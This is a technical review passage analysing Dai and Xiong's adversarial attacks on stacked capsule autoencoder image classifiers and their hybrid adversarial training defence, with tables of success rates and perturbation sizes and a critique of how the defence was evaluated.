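Dai and Xiong kept pixels within the valid range using a method from Carlini and Wagner, who replaced the pixels with a variable that can take any value. Carlini and Wagner decided against clipping after every step because it works badly with optimisers that use past gradients, since it changes the image in a way those gradients do not reflect. They also decided against clipping inside the objective because it can leave a pixel stuck outside the range, where its derivative is zero.

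Dai and Xiong's version first converts each pixel to w = arctanh(2x − 1), then searches for a change p′ to w:

x + δ = ½(tanh(w + p′) + 1)

The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the right side always lies between 0 and 1. For a pixel of 0.5, w is 0, and p′ = 1 raises the pixel to 0.88. For a pixel of 0.9, w is 1.10, and the same p′ raises it only to 0.985. (For a pixel that is exactly 0 or 1, w would be infinite, so Dai and Xiong multiply 2x − 1 by a constant to avoid this.)

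The weight λ sets the balance between a small perturbation and a strong attack. If it is too low, the optimiser leaves the label unchanged, and if it is too high, the perturbation becomes larger than necessary. The algorithm therefore searches for λ:

1. Start with λ = 100, a lower bound of 0 and no upper bound.
2. Run the Adam optimiser for 300 steps from a random p′, and record the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
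3. If any step changed the label, make λ the new upper bound. Otherwise, make it the new lower bound.
4. Set λ to the midpoint of the bounds, or multiply it by 10 if there is still no upper bound.
5. Repeat from step 2, for nine rounds in total.

If every round succeeds, λ halves each time and ends at about 0.39. The full search takes 2,700 optimiser steps per image, compared with 100 for the gradient-direction update.

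The main change from Carlini and Wagner's attack is the function f. Their preferred version reaches its minimum as soon as the image has the target label, so the optimiser can then focus on reducing the perturbation. With the sum of presences, further suppression still lowers f after the label has changed, which makes the search for λ and the record of the smallest success more important. Carlini and Wagner tried seven objectives on MNIST and found a threefold difference in perturbation size between the best and the worst, so a better objective might also reduce the perturbations needed for the SCAE.

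### The mask

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images have black backgrounds, on which even faint grey specks stand out. To keep the changes on or near the object, Dai and Xiong multiply them by a mask. The mask value of a pixel is the mean brightness of the 3 × 3 square around it:

mᵢ = (xᵢ + the sum of its eight neighbours) / 9

A white pixel in the middle of a thick stroke has a mask value of 1. A black pixel with three white neighbours has a value of 0.33, and one surrounded by black has a value of 0.

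Each algorithm applies the mask differently. Gradient-direction update multiplies each step by the mask, so pixels no longer all move by α. For the black pixel with three white neighbours, a step of 0.05 shrinks to 0.017. The optimiser version multiplies the whole perturbation by the mask, which cannot produce an invalid pixel because the result always lies between the original value and the unmasked one. Pixel saliency to capsules multiplies the derivatives by the mask, so the mask affects which pixels the attack chooses but not how far they change. This attack only darkens lit pixels, so it doesn't need the mask to protect the background, but the mask does steer it towards the middle of strokes.

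### Success rates and perturbation sizes

Dai and Xiong trained a separate SCAE on each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and ten of the 43 classes in GTSRB. For each dataset, they built one k-means classifier from prior presences and another from posterior presences. They then attacked 5,000 images that the classifier labelled correctly. Each cell gives the success rate, then the mean L2 size of the perturbations, with the standard deviation in brackets.

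| Dataset and classifier | Gradient-direction update | Pixel saliency to capsules | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, prior | 97.90%, 2.63 (1.08) | 100%, 3.80 (1.53) | 100%, 1.08 (0.60) |
| MNIST, posterior | 89.94%, 3.10 (1.31) | 99.94%, 4.50 (1.64) | 100%, 1.18 (0.62) |
| Fashion-MNIST, prior | 98.36%, 3.05 (1.56) | 99.60%, 4.09 (1.84) | 100%, 1.42 (0.90) |
| Fashion-MNIST, posterior | 96.86%, 3.08 (1.63) | 96.22%, 4.02 (1.91) | 100%, 1.36 (0.99) |
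| GTSRB, prior | 100%, 2.19 (0.87) | 97.78%, 3.74 (1.85) | 100%, 0.96 (0.35) |
| GTSRB, posterior | 100%, 2.70 (1.23) | 97.92%, 4.31 (2.40) | 100%, 0.83 (0.50) |

The average success rate over all 18 settings is 98.6%. The optimiser succeeded on every image, including those closest to the "everything off" cluster, and always needed the smallest perturbations, often less than half the size of the next smallest. For the images closest to that cluster, its perturbations probably raised some presences outside S, although this did not improve f.

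Gradient-direction update did worst against the posterior classifier on MNIST, where it failed on about one image in ten. The optimiser changed the label of every image it tried in the same setting, so these were failures of the search. The flat ends of the sigmoid may be partly responsible. Dai and Xiong used the training noise on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but not on GTSRB, and gradient-direction update reached 100% only on GTSRB. This is only weak evidence for this explanation, because the datasets also differ in many other ways.

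The comparison of perturbation sizes favours the optimiser. It is the only algorithm that directly minimises the L2 size, and it takes 27 times as many steps as gradient-direction update. Gradient-direction update is also at a disadvantage because its steps are long. On a colour image with 4,800 values, a single unmasked step of 0.05 has an L2 size of about 3.46, which is more than the average total of 2.19 on GTSRB. Dai and Xiong must therefore have shrunk the steps on GTSRB too, probably with the mask, and many of the attacks probably succeeded within the first few steps. A smaller α could have reduced the perturbations considerably.

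(The averages may also include failures. When gradient-direction update fails, it returns the original image, whose perturbation has size 0. If Dai and Xiong counted these on MNIST with the posterior classifier, the average for successful attacks would be 3.45 instead of 3.10.)

For the saliency attack, the number of changed pixels would be a more natural measure than the L2 size, but Dai and Xiong do not report it. For MNIST with the prior classifier, a minimum can be calculated from the table. No pixel can change by more than 1, so the number of changed pixels is at least the square of the L2 size. With a mean L2 size of 3.80 and a standard deviation of 1.53, the minimum is about 17 pixels on average. Wiyatno and Xu's darkening version of JSMA changed 16.9 pixels on average on an ordinary MNIST network. The actual number for the SCAE is probably higher than 17, because a pixel changes by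 1 only if it starts white and the attack chooses it twice.

### Accuracy before the attack

The success rates cover only images that the classifier labelled correctly, which excludes a large share of the images outside MNIST. Clean accuracy was about 98% on MNIST with both classifiers. On Fashion-MNIST, it was 63.20% with prior presences and 63.79% with posterior presences. On the ten GTSRB classes, it was 60.11% and 56.14%, respectively.

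Dai and Xiong left out SVHN and CIFAR-10 because Kosiorek and colleagues had reached only 55.33% and 25.01% accuracy on them. But the posterior classifier's accuracy on GTSRB is almost as low as the SVHN figure, even though Dai and Xiong used only ten of the 43 GTSRB classes because accuracy on the full set was poor. When a clustering puts more than a third of images in the wrong cluster, many of the correctly classified images probably lie close to a boundary, so a high attack success rate on them is unsurprising.

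The MNIST results are the best evidence because the SCAE classifies clean digits well. With the prior classifier, accuracy falls from 97.82% to about 2% under the gradient-direction update and to 0% under the optimiser.

### No fixed bound and few baselines

None of the three algorithms limits the size of the perturbation, so the success rates mostly measure how reliable the search is. The L2 sizes of the perturbations are better evidence of how fragile the model is. On GTSRB with the prior classifier, the optimiser's mean L2 size is 0.96, less than half the 2.17 that results from changing every value by 8/255.

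In the follow-up study *Towards Robust Stacked Capsule Autoencoder with Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Dai and Xiong (2022) added L2 limits of 4 on MNIST and 5 on Fashion-MNIST. They ran the optimiser attack on newly trained models, mainly to test a defence, but also attacked undefended SCAEs.

| Dataset and classifier | No attack | Optimiser attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, prior | 97.40% | 0.38% |
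| MNIST, posterior | 97.63% | 0.76% |
| Fashion-MNIST, prior | 67.71% | 3.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, posterior | 66.83% | 1.86% |

These are proper robust accuracies, but the limits are generous. Turning 16 black pixels white also gives an L2 size of 4. Dai and Xiong say that perturbations within these limits are imperceptible, but they did not test this with people. The typical perturbation in the first study was much smaller, so the SCAE's accuracy would probably still have been low under a tighter limit.

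Neither study includes an attack on a convolutional network under the same conditions, so we cannot tell from them whether the SCAE is more or less robust than one. Earlier results allow a rough comparison on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner attacked a convolutional network and found a mean L2 perturbation size of 1.36 when they counted only the easiest wrong class for each image. Michels and colleagues reported 1.07 on their convolutional network using DeepFool, which also accepts any wrong label. The SCAE's 1.08 is in the same range, even though the mask restricted where the attack could make changes. The image sizes, networks and amounts of computation all differed, but these results give no sign that the SCAE resists attack better than an ordinary network.

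Dai and Xiong also do not compare their attacks with random noise. They write that the SCAE is less vulnerable to random perturbations because it considers the spatial relationships between parts, but they do not test this. Adding random noise with the same L2 norm and mask as the attack perturbation would show how much the perturbation's direction matters. This test would be most informative on Fashion-MNIST and GTSRB, where noise alone might move many images across a cluster boundary.

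### A set that never changes

The attacker chooses S once, from the clean image, and keeps it throughout the attack. However, a class can have several object capsules, and f does not include those outside S. If the perturbation switches on one of these that also supports the original label, the label may stay the same even after every capsule in S is off.

Recomputing S at every step could weaken the attack, because once capsules for a wrong class become active, the rule would add them to S and the attack would start to suppress them too. It would be better to choose the capsules from the centre of the image's original cluster, or to use the flip condition as the objective. Both options require the cluster centres, which a white-box attacker has.

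The set also has no target class. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker would have to activate the capsules typical of that class, whose presences usually start near 0, at the other flat end of the sigmoid.

### Rotation and the structure of the image

The SCAE's designers intended it to recognise objects from different viewpoints. After training on padded and shifted digits, it classified 92.2% of AffNIST's distorted digits correctly. The journal version of the attack paper reports that rotating or resizing the attacked images makes them less effective, but gives no figures. This could matter in practice, because a camera rarely records an object at exactly the angle and size the attacker planned for. Rotation and resizing are not a reliable defence, though, because an attacker could average the gradient over many rotated and resized copies of the image, as Athalye and colleagues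 did against defences that alter the input at random.

Dai and Xiong also conclude that their attack fools the SCAE without changing the structure of the image or the poses of its parts. They base this on how the attacked images look. They do not report whether the part capsules still detected the same parts in the same poses, although the model outputs these for every image. Comparing the part capsules' outputs before and after an attack would show which stage fails. The first stage is a convolutional network, so the perturbation may make it detect the wrong parts. In that case, the second stage could process the geometry correctly and still produce the wrong answer.

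### Other models that label by clustering

Labels that come from clustering are also vulnerable to attackers who cannot see inside the model. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) trained a generative network to produce perturbations using only the clustering model's outputs. The attack was highly successful against several leading models, and the unsupervised defences they tried did not stop it. It also significantly reduced the performance of Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces. The attack needs neither presences nor gradients from the clustering model, so hiding the SCAE's internal outputs would probably not be enough to protect it.

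*Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) replaces the SCAE's first stage with FlowCapsules, another part-finding model, but keeps the object capsules and labels images with k-means. Dai and Xiong's rule for S needs only a list of object presences, so an attacker could apply it unchanged to this model, as long as the new first stage gives a usable gradient.

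## Training the stacked capsule autoencoder to resist attack

In their 2022 follow-up study, Dai and Xiong proposed hybrid adversarial training, a defence against their own attack on object-capsule presences. It changes how the SCAE learns and adds nothing to the model at test time.

### Adversarial training without labels

Ordinary adversarial training penalises wrong labels on attacked images. But the SCAE trains without labels or class scores, and the clusters used to convert its object presences into digits are only created after training, using k-means.

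Dai and Xiong therefore use the clean image as the correct answer. The SCAE already learns partly by reconstructing its input. For an attacked input, they measure the error of the reconstruction against the clean original. Let R(u → v) be the reconstruction loss for input u and target v, and let O(u) be the rest of the SCAE's loss, including the sparsity losses and the term that makes objects predict the poses of parts. The loss is then

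O(x) + R(x → x) for a clean image,

O(x + δ) + R(x + δ → x) for an attacked one.

The second line rewards the model for discarding the perturbation. Clean and attacked batches alternate, to limit the harm to clean accuracy.

This loss protects the label only indirectly. Kosiorek and colleagues' model builds the reconstruction by arranging part templates, so R mainly corrects the parts. R does not require the object presences to stay the same under attack, although the attack lowers them and the classifier uses only them.

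### Learning from a teacher

Adversarial distillation compares the presences directly. It uses an ordinary, already trained SCAE as the teacher and a new SCAE with the same structure as the student. The teacher receives the clean image and the student receives the attacked one. With E for the list of presences, the student's loss is

(1 − λ)·[O(x + δ) + R(x + δ → x)] + λ·‖E_teacher(x) − E_student(x + δ)‖₂

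The first term is the adversarial training loss, and the second pulls the student's presences towards the teacher's. Dai and Xiong set λ to 0.5 and again alternate with clean batches, in which both models receive the same image. (Their printed formula swaps the clean and attacked images in the first term, which would teach the student to draw the perturbation. Their description implies the order given here.)

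Suppose the teacher's presences on a clean image are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.05, and an attack changes the student's to 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3. The distance is 0.93. Restoring only the first two presences would still leave a distance of 0.39. The term therefore penalises switching on the wrong capsules as well as switching off the right ones.

### Combining the two

Dai and Xiong argue that the student inherits vulnerabilities from an undefended teacher. Their hybrid method therefore uses the teacher for only the first 50 passes through the training data, followed by 50 passes of adversarial training without it. The other two methods, tested separately, each ran for 100 passes. It is not obvious how the student would inherit the vulnerabilities, since the teacher processes only clean images.

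### Generating the training images

The training attack is a faster version of the optimiser attack. It minimises the same objective, here called J, over the same variable p′, but replaces the Adam optimiser with gradient-sign steps:

p′ ← p′ − sign(∇J(p′))

| | Training attack | Test attack |
|---|---|---|
| Capsules to suppress | Those above the mean presence | The same |
| Update | Gradient sign, step of 1 | Adam |
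| Steps per image | 150 | 2,700 |
| Classifier to fool | Linear, on posterior presences | K-means, on prior or posterior presences |
| L2 limit | None | 4 on MNIST, 5 on Fashion-MNIST |

Dai and Xiong use a linear classifier during training to avoid rerunning k-means as the weights change. The classifier learns from labels, so the defence is not entirely unsupervised. However, the attack uses the classifier only to decide which perturbations count as successes.

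Dai and Xiong's training attack keeps the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so their training images tend to lie just past the decision boundary. In the min-max training of Mądry and colleagues, the attacker instead looks for the most damaging perturbation within a fixed bound. Dai and Xiong's training has no such bound to specify how large a perturbation the model should learn to withstand.

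### Accuracy with and without the attack

Dai and Xiong built new k-means classifiers for each trained model and attacked 5,000 randomly chosen images per classifier. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack. The last row is a control that replaces the hybrid's distillation phase with ordinary training.

| Training | MNIST, prior | MNIST, posterior | Fashion-MNIST, prior | Fashion-MNIST, posterior |
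|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97.40% / 0.38% | 97.63% / 0.76% | 67.71% / 3.82% | 66.83% / 1.86% |
| Adversarial training | 85.18% / 58.56% | 80.97% / 64.50% | 58.87% / 20.70% | 59.64% / 37.94% |
| Adversarial distillation | 97.68% / 66.80% | 97.92% / 58.26% | 61.15% / 36.20% | 61.03% / 25.62% |
| Hybrid | 95.22% / 81.36% | 95.85% / 82.14% | 59.17% / 37.38% | 60.98% / 37.20% |
| Ordinary, then adversarial training | 96.74% / 42.20% | 96.94% / 51.90% | 60.11% / 33.26% | 61.74% / 33.92% |

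The headline accuracy of 82.14% is for the hybrid on MNIST, with the posterior classifier and perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 4. The undefended model scored 0.76% in the same test.

On MNIST, the hybrid was clearly the most robust and lost only about 2 percentage points of clean accuracy, while adversarial training alone lost 12 to 17. Adversarial distillation kept all the clean accuracy but was less robust than the hybrid. On both datasets, distillation resisted attack better than adversarial training when the classifier used prior presences, but worse when it used posterior ones.

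Dai and Xiong conclude from the control that distillation is necessary for the hybrid's robustness. Replacing distillation with ordinary training cut MNIST accuracy under attack from 81.36% to 42.20% with the prior classifier. But the control also had only half as much training on attacked images, because its first 50 passes used none. A fairer control would keep the attacked images in the first phase and remove only the comparison with the teacher. The control shows that a teacher isn't needed to preserve clean accuracy on MNIST, since ordinary training followed by adversarial training was slightly more accurate on clean images than the hybrid.

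The Fashion-MNIST results are less convincing. All the defences lowered clean accuracy by about 5 to 9 points, and adversarial training alone slightly outperformed the hybrid under attack with the posterior classifier. Dai and Xiong attribute the smaller benefit to the SCAE's poor fit to this dataset, which also makes it a weaker teacher. They report no repeated training runs. Their two undefended models, trained with the same main settings, differed by 4.5 points in clean accuracy with the prior classifier (63.20% in their first study and 67.71% in the second). The hybrid's lead of 3 to 4 points over the control could therefore be due to chance.

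### Reading an accuracy from a minimum-size attack

The optimiser attack doesn't bound the size of the perturbation during its search, and the limit of 4 is used only afterwards to decide whether the smallest perturbation found counts. Accuracy at the limit is roughly the share of images for which the search found no perturbation small enough, so it can be read as an ordinary robust accuracy. A single search gives the accuracy at every limit, which Dai and Xiong plot. Like any robust accuracy measured with an attack, the figure is an upper bound on the true value.

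Dai and Xiong do not state the attack's success rate on the defended models with no limit on the perturbation. That rate should be 100%, so reporting it would help to test whether the search works. If the search finds no perturbation for an image, it returns the original, which then counts in the defence's favour.

Images that the model misclassified before the attack also complicate the count. The attack stops at any change from the model's original label, so it can accidentally correct a wrong one. On MNIST, these corrections could add at most 4.15 points to the headline figure, and subtracting them would still leave about 78%. On Fashion-MNIST, where the hybrid misclassifies about 40% of clean images, they could matter much more and might even account for all of the undefended model's 3.82%.

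The limit of 4 is also large enough to turn some digits into others. A white bar of 16 pixels, which just fits within the limit, could close the top of an open 4 and make it a 9. More generally, if two images of different digits are no more than 8 apart, their midpoint is within 4 of both, and a classifier can label that midpoint correctly for only one of them. Counting such pairs in the test set would give a ceiling on any classifier's accuracy at this limit and show whether 82% is plausible.

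### Attacks the defence has not faced

Dai and Xiong appear to have generated new attack images for each trained model, with access to its weights. This is a much better test than reusing images made for the undefended SCAE. The test attack was also stronger than the training attack, with 18 times as many steps.

But both attacks suppress capsules chosen by the same rule and minimise the same objective. The results therefore show that the model resists suppression of its most active capsules, and leave open what happens when an attacker pursues another goal. The defended models did not face the gradient-direction or saliency attacks from the first study either. An attacker who knows about the defence could try several alternatives:

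- Use the cluster centres to move the presences towards another cluster.
- Target the values before the final sigmoid, which avoids its flat ends.
- Use a black-box method such as the boundary attack.

The second and third would help detect gradient masking. Distillation trains the student to reproduce presences that are mostly close to 0 or 1, so it may leave the attacker with very small gradients. If the boundary attack found perturbations much smaller than 4 on many of the images where the optimiser failed, masking would explain part of the 82.14%.

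Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, whereas a defender has to show that none does. Dai and Xiong's results support the narrower claim that the hybrid resists their original attack better than the undefended model does. With the posterior classifier on MNIST, that attack needed a mean L2 perturbation of only 1.18 against the undefended model in the first study. Against the hybrid, it found no successful perturbation of size 4 or less for about four images in five.

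### Trained defences for capsule networks with routing

When Marchisio and colleagues trained DeepCaps on PGD images, the network also became harder to fool with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which they had not used in training. The hybrid SCAE still needs to be tested in the same way, against an attack whose objective differs from the one used in training.

*Increasing the adversarial robustness and explainability of capsule networks with γ-capsules* combines PGD training with a new routing rule. The rule weights votes by their distance from the higher capsule's output, so each lower capsule sends most of its weight to one higher capsule. Under PGD on MNIST at ε = 0.3, this network kept 92.40% accuracy. A network with dynamic routing kept only 0.25%, but it apparently had no adversarial training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new rule. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained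 convolutional network reached 93.2% at the same bound without capsules.

The paper also reports 20.11% accuracy at ε = 0.5 as evidence of extra robustness. Since an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey at that bound, the attack must have missed successful perturbations. It apparently used 40 steps of 0.01, which can move a pixel by only 0.4 from its starting value.

*Learning with Capsules* mistakenly reports that Gu and colleagues' adversarial training with vote attacks kept 55.3% accuracy, down from 94.7%. Those numbers match the undetected rate and success rate of their vote attack on Fashion-MNIST. AdvCapsNet, by Li, Su and Zhu (2021), also applies adversarial training to a network with dynamic routing.

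Garg, Alexander and Kothari (2017) combined adversarial training of a capsule network with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones marking which thresholds the value exceeds. *Thermometer Encoding* (2018) reports that the encoding raised the best MNIST accuracy under white-box attack from 93.20% to 94.30% on neural networks without capsules. The encoding blocks the gradient because, like rounding, it changes in jumps. When Athalye and colleagues attacked it with an approximate gradient on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, accuracy with the encoding alone fell to 0%. Any lasting robustness in the capsule version would therefore probably come from the adversarial training.
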